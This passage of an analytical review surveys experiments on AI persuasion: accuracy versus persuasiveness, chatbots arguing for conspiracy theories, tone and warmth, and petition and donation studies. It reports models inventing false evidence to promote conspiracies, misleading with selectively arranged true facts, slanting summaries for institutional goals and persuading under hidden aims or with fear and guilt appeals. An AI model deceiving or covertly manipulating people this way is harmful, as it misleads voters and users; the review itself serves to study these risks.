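LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes the pattern as a trade-off in which the most persuasive AI arguments tend to be the least accurate. This fits these models, but "trade-off" suggests that a persuader has to give up accuracy to gain influence. The table doesn't support a fixed ratio between the two. Reward-model selection increased persuasion two-thirds as much as the GPT-4o update did, but reduced accuracy less than a fifth as much.

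### Inaccuracy as a by-product

The information prompt increased the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the accuracy rates above imply roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims per conversation with the prompt, and at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate without it. The extra persuasion could have come entirely from the additional accurate claims.

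Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate the two by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, and it became no more persuasive. The P value implies an interval of about −1.7 to +0.3 points for the change in persuasion, so a large gain is unlikely. But if each conversation contained ten claims, the instruction added only about one false claim every four conversations, so the experiment can't show how persuasive a model would be if it fabricated much more.

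The researchers also compared all their experimental conditions and found that those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. With the total held constant, an extra false claim means one fewer true claim, so the analysis estimates the effect of replacing a true claim with a false one. If the replacement makes no difference, that would mean false claims persuade about as well as true ones, not that they have no effect.

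The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that worked on the study, makes the same distinction in *How do AI models persuade?* It suggests that as models add claims, they run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. If so, accuracy should fall least on topics with plenty of good evidence.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A better test has the same model argue for true and false conclusions with equal freedom to lie. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75 took part. They were then randomly assigned to a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified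 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. In both, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. The third experiment, discussed below, required accuracy.

| Model | People | Shift when arguing for the theory (95% interval) | Shift when arguing against it (95% interval) | False claims, for and against |
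|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5% and 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8% and 4.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9% and 4.0% |

The shifts are changes in belief from before to after the conversation, in the direction the model argued. There was no control group, but in earlier studies of this kind, people who chatted about something else hardly changed their belief. Claims count as false if they were rated below 40 out of 100, a stricter definition than in the levers study.

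In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against one. The share of ordinary GPT-4o's claims that were false was five times as high when it argued for the theory, but this had no measurable effect on its persuasiveness. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

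Listeners didn't seem to notice the falsehoods. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more new information from them. An analysis of all four experiments combined found slightly better ratings for the model that argued against the theories, so the preference in the first experiment isn't reliable. Neither result suggests that people rated the model lower because it lied.

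Accurate arguments did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Accurate arguments more often led people to abandon a theory, while lies more often produced small increases in belief.

Corrections also worked. After the model had promoted a theory, participants read that it might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, which left it 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. But these corrections came immediately, from a model that had the full transcript, and someone misled by a chatbot at home would rarely get one like that.

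### Questions with a right answer

Conspiracy theories are unusual, and people may judge evidence better on other subjects. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with one right and one wrong option. They chose hard questions, and a test group got only 47% right.

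In the first experiment, 123 psychology students discussed five of these questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. On the last question, the model always disagreed with the student. Students switched to its answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% of the time when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.461).

They were least sure about that last question, so they knew little they could check the argument against. Across all four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident. On the first question, where confidence was high, the model won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, but this difference was not significant either (P = 0.083).

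People could learn to distrust an inaccurate model if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Jones and colleagues point out that political questions may never get a decisive answer, so a voter may never learn that a chatbot's arguments were unreliable.

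### Telling the model to be accurate

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. GPT-4o could evidently distinguish true claims from false ones well enough to follow the instruction.

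The number of checkable claims about the theory fell only slightly, from 12.6 to 12.0 per conversation. Information density can't explain such a large drop in persuasion, so the content of the claims, or how the model presented them, must matter too.

Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it once it began to list accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. By these figures, non-compliance and weaker arguments each account for about half of the drop.

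This is promising evidence for a safeguard that is very easy to add, with some qualifications. The researchers compared separate experiments rather than randomly assigning the accuracy instruction. Participants averaged 59 years old in the second experiment and 48 in the third, although the stable effect of arguing against the theories suggests that the age difference mattered little. The researchers also did not preregister the third experiment separately, and they label its results exploratory. Finally, they compared the accuracy instruction with a prompt in which they invited the model to lie. An ordinary campaign prompt would contain no instruction about lying, so adding an accuracy instruction to it might change less.

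The person who writes the instructions can also leave this one out, so a safeguard against dishonest users has to be part of the model. The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, shows that such a safeguard is possible. The researchers again allowed invented evidence and tested four leading models with their normal safety settings.

| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to do so | False claims | Change in belief in the theory |
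|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 was instructed to convince people of the theory, but it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. As a result, people who talked to it believed the theory less afterwards. The other three models mostly complied. Of these, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the largest share and raised it the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that models persuade more by making more false claims.

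Those three models also weren't consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Claude moved belief more when promoting theories than when arguing against them (23.2 points compared with 17.1). Gemini did the reverse (16.1 and 25.3), and Grok was about equally effective in both directions.

Truth had a clearer advantage in what people said they would post publicly. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the proportion who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it increased that proportion by less than 9 points with Claude or Grok, and both increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than what they come to believe.

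### Misleading people with true facts

GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points even when it had to be accurate, and only 5.9% of its claims were false. It could do this by choosing and arranging facts. For example, a model could truthfully report that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and now refuses to release certain files, and leave the listener to connect the two. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

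Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, may work almost as well as lying. In the second experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the overall average of 11.9. The comparison was not randomized, and participants in those conversations may have picked theories with more real evidence behind them. Still, it shows that a model can be very persuasive without making many false claims.

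*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how models slant true information. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which someone must decide something, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each model summarized the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing sales. They tested 12 model configurations, which included some models both with and without extra reasoning.

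The goal rarely changed which facts the models included. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B, which changed most, shifted its balance of facts by only about one fact in every eleven summaries. Instead, the models put favourable facts earlier and described the facts more favourably, for example by calling an accurate maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

JANUS measures only the models' texts, so it can't show whether such slanting changes anyone's decision. It may also understate the problem of omission. The models were given a list of six facts, so leaving one out would have been conspicuous. In a political conversation, a model selects a dozen facts from all those it could cite, and the listener can't see what it left out.

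An instruction to be accurate is a poor defence here because it applies only to individual claims. A broader instruction could also require the overall impression to be accurate, but a model or a regulator would then have to judge what a fair impression is. People can also be warned that models may present information selectively and emphasize one side of an issue, as readers were in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

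### Value questions and mixed evidence

The accuracy instruction hindered the model when it argued for conspiracy theories, because most of them were false and left it short of good material. On many political questions, neither side has that handicap. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the study with debaters and canvassers, asked, for example, whether Britain should remain a monarchy despite the expense and the lack of an elected head of state. A fact-checker can verify what the monarchy costs, but not how much an unelected head of state should matter. Models on both sides could follow an accuracy instruction perfectly and remain persuasive. Accuracy alone doesn't make a model unpersuasive, since the accurate arguments against conspiracy theories moved belief by 11 points.

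On other questions, there is good evidence for both sides. Raising the state pension age, another issue in that study, would save public money but also keep more people in demanding jobs into their late sixties. If there are ten solid facts on each side, a model can present only the ten that suit its case and still score 100% for accuracy. Refusing to argue, as GPT-5.2 did with conspiracy theories, makes little sense when reasonable people disagree, because it would rule out ordinary political advocacy. Costello and colleagues tested the accuracy instruction only on conspiracy theories, so its effect on disputes like these is unknown.

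Human advocates also select their facts, and some get facts wrong. In the expert-humans study, some of the six AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The six included recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers argue that the effect on public knowledge depends on what AI persuasion replaces. A chatbot that gets one claim in ten wrong would leave people better informed if it replaced a more misleading leaflet, and worse informed if it replaced a careful newspaper report.

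## Fluent style, confident tone and warmth

Chatbots write smooth prose, seldom sound unsure and often compliment the user. Any of these traits could make the same facts more convincing, but counting factual claims doesn't measure the way chatbots word them.

### Four features that usually come together

Fluent style, confident tone and warmth tend to appear in the same replies, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from human persuaders. GPT-4 also made more arguments, used more long words, agreed with people more often and offered more pleasantries. Researchers have to change one feature at a time to find out which of them persuades.

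| Feature | How to vary it alone | Why it might persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, or ease of reading | Put the same claims in simple or convoluted sentences | People may mistake ease of reading for truth |
| Expressed confidence | Replace "might be" with "is definitely" | Certainty may look like a sign of knowledge |
| Warmth | Add or remove greetings, praise and emojis | People may lower their guard with a friendly partner |
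| Perceived source | Show the same text and change who people think wrote it | People may defer to an expert, or not bother to argue with a machine |

The best-known theory of when such features matter is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking an argument through. As Yazan and colleagues summarize the theory, people can examine the content (the central route) or go by superficial cues (the peripheral route), and a change of mind tends to last longer when it comes by the central route. Someone who cares about pensions and has time to read may check whether the figures support the conclusion, while someone glancing at a phone on the bus may notice only that the writer sounds sure. If the theory is right, experiments with paid, attentive participants may understate how much tone matters elsewhere.

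Cues and content overlap, though. "The 2016 Olympics might have been in Rio" is a weaker claim than "the 2016 Olympics were in Rio", so a reader who finds the first sentence less convincing may be responding sensibly to its meaning.

### Hedged and certain answers

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) changed only how confident the text sounded by swapping individual words, using "might" or "possibly" in a hedged version, "likely" in a neutral one and "definitely" in a confident one. The researchers then checked that the swaps had not changed other features, such as length.

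In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied both the confidence of AI replies and the amount of information in them. Each of 304 Americans rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading one AI reply to each. Low-detail replies had one source, one fact and at most one statistic, while high-detail replies had at least two of each. A model then rewrote the replies to sound unsure ("I'm not sure") or emphatic ("undoubtedly") without changing the content.

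| Wording | Average shift towards the AI's position, points | Judgements that moved away from it | How much people felt the AI had influenced them, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% | 56.7 |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 17.6% | 63.1 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 17.5% | 61.9 |

In Wu and colleagues' study, hedged AI replies were 5 points less persuasive than neutral ones, and emphatic replies were no more persuasive than neutral ones. Neutral replies also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged replies did, while emphatic replies did not clearly do so. The model wrote in the neutral style by default, so a persuader would probably gain little by telling it to sound more certain.

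Extra detail added an estimated 3.7 points (P = 0.001). Removing hedges therefore helped about as much as adding a few facts in this experiment, which is the best evidence that tone matters alongside information. But an AI can make dozens of claims in a conversation, far more than the few facts added here, so the experiment can't show whether tone or information matters more in general.

Wording had more effect on people whose initial beliefs were weak. That could mean they relied more on cues, but detail also had more effect on them, so they may simply have been easier to persuade.

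In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the information prompt made GPT-5 hedge more. Hedging makes a message less persuasive, which may help explain why the prompt backfired with that model.

Accepting an AI's answer is different from changing an opinion. Researchers call following an AI's advice in a decision "reliance", and people may do it without much conviction if they have nothing better to go on. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34% when the researchers added hedges only to answers they knew were wrong. Acceptance of correct answers, which had no hedges, went from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

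The results were less encouraging when the AI used its own uncertainty to decide where to hedge. It hedged 29 wrong answers and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 15.8 percentage points for the wrong answers it had hedged and by 18.4 points for correct answers overall, and both changes could be due to chance. Hedging can therefore protect people from errors, but only if the model's uncertainty is a good guide to when it is wrong.

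### Greetings, praise and emojis

In their flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues varied the assistant's warmth and its contextualization (explaining things through the person's job or hobbies). The warm assistant, unlike the neutral one, praised the user's question and added emojis. The researchers measured persuasion by how far people's confidence in the experts fell, on a scale from 0 to 100.

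Warmth alone made the assistant 7.2 points less persuasive (P = 0.031), and contextualization alone made it 7.1 points less persuasive (P = 0.033). An assistant with both features was 3.6 points less persuasive than one with neither, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that praise may have revealed an intent to persuade, and that emojis may have looked unprofessional in a discussion of public money. References to someone's hobbies may seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one, which would explain why the two features reduced persuasiveness less together than separately.

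These estimates are uncertain. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 9.5 points or more. Warmth and contextualization also changed the length and readability of the replies. After the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither warmth nor contextualization had a clear effect on its own.

In the experiment, praise and analogies each made the replies easier to read, but neither made them more convincing, so the result does not support the idea that fluency persuades. The experiment did not test fluency on its own, though, because the praise or analogies may have put people off.

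Neither feature had a detectable effect on people's decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. There was no control group, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests that the assistant caused most of the changes. Tone did affect how much people trusted the experts.

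### Donation chatbots with personalities

Fundraisers often rely on emotion, so charity appeals are a natural place to look for an effect of tone. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the UK and the EU chat for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot collecting for an invented wildlife charity. Each of the chatbot's eight versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. Participants then said how much of a virtual €10 they would donate.

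Donations did not differ clearly across the eight chatbot versions (P = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones (P = 0.05), even though people found the pessimistic ones less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them. Emotional and rational appeals raised similar amounts.

People who trusted the chatbot more gave more, about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. But the researchers did not assign trust at random, and generous people may rate a charity's chatbot as more trustworthy. The result for pessimism also suggests that people can trust a chatbot less without donating less.

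The experiment provides little evidence about authority, because many people did not notice how authoritative the chatbot was. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified the chatbot's attitude and 74% its type of appeal, but only 59% identified its level of authority. Fewer than a quarter recognized the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive. The main experiment also had only about 45 people per version and no version with a neutral style.

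Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Sensed but Not Told* that the chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations, both in this study and in an earlier one on emotional language.

Their own experiment had a more positive result for tone. Twenty-four people wore headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received these measurements and was told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. People moved 0.57 points further towards its position in these conversations than in the others, on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). But in the other half, the model had neither the measurements nor the instructions, so telling it to choose its tone carefully might have worked just as well without the measurements.

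Building rapport first may also help in some settings. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI tried to change people's attitudes to their eating habits in a conversation with a second AI present. When the second AI was persuaded, people changed their attitudes more if the conversation had started with an icebreaker. When it was not, people who had done the icebreaker changed less than those in conversations without a second AI. The icebreaker may have made people more likely to follow the second AI, whether or not it was persuaded.

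### Who people think is speaking

People may respond differently to the same words if they think a machine wrote them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model always wrote the replies and argued against the person's view, but the researchers told some people that they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

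Tomaino's explanation for this is that people think an AI can't change its mind, so they see little point in arguing with it. Arguing strengthens people's opinions by making them think of more reasons for what they already believe, so people who don't argue miss out on this protection against persuasion.

Three variations support the explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that it could be persuaded, and when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its advantage when people read a message they couldn't reply to.

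Other researchers have not found this advantage. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment where 955 people talked with an AI that used facts to argue against an unfounded belief they held. The researchers introduced it as either an AI tool or a human expert, and gave it a human-like tone in some conversations. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. The results may differ because people are as reluctant to argue with an expert as with a machine, whereas Tomaino's participants compared the AI with someone like themselves. Facts about a conspiracy theory are also harder to answer than a stranger's opinion about exercise.

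The results for one-way messages are easier to reconcile, because people can be open to an argument without accepting it. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek in which everyone read the same argument against their own view. People who thought an AI had written it were more open to the argument and more willing to share it. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports on a study of more than 1,500 Americans in which labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author made no difference to how much people changed their opinions.

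If Tomaino is right, the AI's advantage may be larger in everyday conversation, where people usually know they are talking to an AI, than it was in the contest with debaters and canvassers. But arguing back offers limited protection, since belief in conspiracy theories still fell in *Just the facts* when the researchers asked people to debate the AI.

### How far "fluent" belongs in the claim

Nearly every argument from a modern chatbot is fluent, so fluency can't explain much of why some persuade more than others. It may still be necessary for persuasion. The smallest model in the levers study barely changed opinions, and clumsy writing may be one reason, but such a small model also stores fewer facts.

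Style seems to achieve little without evidence. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of its conversations with GPT-4, and all but one reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In the version that failed, GPT-4 had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence, though it could still write fluently and sound confident. The conversations still worked when GPT-4 was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Banning counterevidence may have had other effects too.

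These generic arguments can therefore fairly be called fluent, but there is no good evidence that fluency causes much of their effect. Researchers have tested tone far less than information. The levers study had tens of thousands of participants, while the experiments on confidence and warmth had a few hundred each. None of them varied ease of reading alone. The clearest result is that hedging makes an AI less convincing, and there is little evidence that extra confidence or warmth makes it more convincing.

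An experiment that separates style from information would need to control both. The test by Hackenburg and colleagues that held an AI to human speed and message length could not separate them because it also changed the number of claims. Researchers could prepare a set of accurate claims on each issue and have a model use either 5 or 20 of them in the same number of words. A second model would then rewrite each reply in easy or difficult prose, with or without hedges, and with or without friendly remarks. Human raters would check that the rewrites changed the style but kept the claims.

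These four choices give 16 versions, but each participant would provide evidence about all four features. Assuming, as before, that final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 12,600 people plus a control group would be enough to detect a one-point effect of any one feature. The researchers should record participants' decisions as well as their opinions, and distract a randomly chosen group of them. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, style should affect the distracted participants more.

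## Changing opinions compared with prompting action

Most experiments on AI persuasion measured opinions, but campaigns and charities usually also want people to act, such as by voting, signing a petition or giving money. Persuasion changes what someone thinks, while mobilization gets them to act, often on a view they already hold. An AI may be better at one than the other, and information may matter less for action than for opinion.

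### Why a change of mind may not lead to action

People often fail to do what they intend. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants. The correlation between intending to exercise and exercising was 0.41, so intentions accounted for about a sixth of the variation in behaviour. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intention led to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

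*Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors* compared many kinds of programme and found that those aimed at knowledge, beliefs or general attitudes changed behaviour least, while those that improved access, provided social support or built habits changed it most.

Suppose 50 people oppose a petition and rate it 30 out of 100, while another 50 support it and rate it 80 but haven't signed it. One conversation moves every opponent from 30 to 50. Average opinion rises by 10 points, but nobody signs, because the former opponents are now only neutral. Another conversation changes no opinions but gets 20 of the supporters to sign. An experiment that measured only opinions would find that the second conversation had no effect.

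### Signatures on real petitions

The main evidence on AI and political action is the April 2026 political-actions study by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each experiment covered eight issues, such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs on farms, and each issue had a petition run by a real organization.

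Participants rated their support for the petition and the organization on seven-point scales, talked with a leading AI model for two to ten turns, and rated both again. The model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics. Participants could then sign the petition in a pop-up window by entering their name and email address, which went to the petition's website. Signing meant giving up a little privacy, unlike moving a slider on a survey.

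The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment could also donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, or raise 3p for the organization with each click in a dull, repetitive task. The researchers describe the effects on behaviour as sizable.

These figures include the effect of simply being urged to sign, because nobody urged the control group. Another group that received only a one-line request would have shown how much the AI's arguments added.

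### Opinion change without more signatures

The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across conditions, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. The researchers planned this analysis in advance only for the second experiment.

Participants also reported how much they had learned. Attitudes changed more in conditions where people said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87), as expected from the levers study. But learning had no such link with signing (−0.15). The first correlation may look stronger than it is because both learning and attitudes were self-reported, whereas signing is an action.

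The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people in each group.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do |
|---|---|
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act |
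| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to a firm pledge in small steps |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting that they did nothing |
| Combined | Choose freely among all of these |

Issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the combined strategy. This is the clearest sign that the information that changes people's attitudes may not be what gets them to act.

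Facts about the issue still worked, however. They had roughly four-fifths of the average effect of the other seven strategies, which raised signing by about 20 points on average. Some of this shortfall may be due to chance, because with groups of this size, the best and worst of eight equally effective strategies would typically differ by about four points.

The low correlations are also inconclusive. The researchers found only small differences among the eight strategies, and chance variation can easily hide differences that small. If each strategy counts as one data point, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +0.8. The experiments found no evidence that attitude effects predict action, but a fairly strong link remains possible.

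### Who changed their mind and who signed

The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who were not yet convinced, but prompted action mostly among people who already supported the petition, as in the example of the 50 opponents and 50 supporters. This explains how a conversation can change opinions without prompting much action, or the reverse.

The scale explains part of the pattern, because someone who starts at 7 out of 7 can't go any higher, even if the conversation makes them much more certain or makes the issue feel more urgent. Some people may therefore have signed because of a change in attitude that the survey couldn't measure. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that changing minds and prompting action appear to be separate processes, but a better measure of conviction among supporters might show that the two are more closely related.

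Whichever explanation is right, a study that measures only opinions can miss AI's influence on people who agree with a cause but have not yet acted. These people matter a great deal to campaigns because they only need to be prompted to act.

### Beliefs and actions in policy, finance and health

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) also measured both beliefs and actions. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked with the model, which had a hidden goal, or read cards with one-sided information. They could then make one commitment that cost nothing and another that seemed to cost part of their bonus.

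| Topic | Belief, compared with the cards | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Moved more | More willing to sign a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Finance | Moved more | No clear difference in requests to see an adviser | More willing to stake the bonus on their investment plan |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference in requests to see an adviser | No clear difference in paying for a trial supplement |

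In the policy conversations, the model changed beliefs and increased people's willingness to sign petitions, but it did not clearly increase donations. Grouping different actions under "behaviour" can therefore hide large differences between them. The chat was compared with cards that also argued for one side, so the lack of a clear difference in donations may mean that both worked. The petitions and non-profit groups were invented, although participants didn't know this until the end.

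The comparison between countries is another case where stronger beliefs and more action did not go together. On policy and health, people in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to make both kinds of commitment, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

The study offers little evidence that emotional pressure makes a model more persuasive. In one condition, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies then contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8% when it was told only to persuade, but it was no more effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. The model may have used them more on people who were resisting, so this doesn't show that they backfired.

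### Information for people who already agree

Facts can still lead to action when they tell willing people what they need to know. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this outside a survey in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*. The HPV vaccine protects against the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer, and families in the parts of China studied had to pay for it themselves. The researchers randomly chose half of 180 school classes and gave the parents of girls in those classes access to a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks. The chatbot drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked.

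Among 1,294 parents with access to the chatbot, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of 1,377 parents without it. Parents with access also scored 0.7 points higher on a ten-point knowledge test, after adjustment. But changes in willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine did not clearly differ between the groups. The researchers counted any parent who had booked or vaccinated as "strongly willing", which should have made a difference in willingness easier to find.

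About 74% of the parents in the chatbot group were already willing to vaccinate at the start, so there were more parents to prompt into action than to persuade. They asked most often about safety and side effects, but also about age limits, prices and how to book. A parent who learns where to get an appointment may book one without becoming any keener on vaccines.

The trial can't show that information alone caused the increase, because parents in the chatbot group received a reminder with the link every four days and the other group received nothing similar. Most of the outcomes counted were appointments that parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other group.

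### AI against professional fundraisers

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested how concrete facts about what individual donations achieve for Save the Children affect giving. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to provide these facts. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude, or with an AI about something non-political, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

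In the June 2026 version of the paper, people who talked with the AI gave 10.8 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked with a canvasser (interval 6.4 to 15.1), or about 11p more per person. In the revised version from November 2026, the difference was 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1), with the AI raising donations by 21.3 points over the control group and the canvassers by 6.6. About four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations.

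In the June figures, the share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more. The canvassers had to type, though, so the experiment can't show how they would have done face to face.

This result suggests that information may help prompt action, but in a different way than in the levers study. Facts about child poverty help someone decide whether a cause is good, while facts about what £1 buys help someone who already thinks it is good decide whether giving is worthwhile. Save the Children is a well-known charity with few opponents, so whether giving was worthwhile probably mattered more to most participants.

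The experiment doesn't show that these facts caused the AI's lead. Every AI conversation used the same strategy, so the experiment had no comparison with an AI that relied on emotion or planning. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including six that the AI's instructions did not mention. In the June version, its largest leads were in helping people plan how to act (15.0 points) and in building up commitment step by step (12.6 points), compared with 10.3 points for giving facts about impact.

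Claude may have used those other techniques without being told to, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated it highly on everything. Either way, the ratings can't show that information in particular was the cause. A direct test would give the same model the same time and number of words, and vary only whether it talked about the results of a donation, the problem itself, or a plan for giving.

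### Generic arguments and the choice of audience

Neither the political-actions study nor the donation experiment compared models that had personal data with models that did not. Their large effects suggest that a general approach may be enough to prompt action, but neither study measured how much tailoring would add. The closest evidence comes from written charity appeals, where tailoring raised donations in only one of two studies by Caffier and colleagues.

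Tailoring may help more with prompting action than with changing opinions. It can help only if the best message differs between people, as it would if unconvinced people need facts about the issue and supporters need a push to act. But the persuader would need to know only whether someone already agrees, which a chatbot can ask.

Personal data may be more useful for choosing an audience. A campaign that wants signatures could use records of past donations or party membership to find people who already agree and send them all the same message.

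All of this evidence concerns fairly easy actions. Signing a petition takes less than a minute, and the donors gave away part of a bonus they had just received. These studies also paid participants for their attention. In the vaccine trial, 49.1% of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional, but only 7.1% booked or vaccinated. The researchers point to the vaccine's price and a shortage of the version most parents wanted, neither of which a better argument could have changed.

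## Attention, memory and months of use

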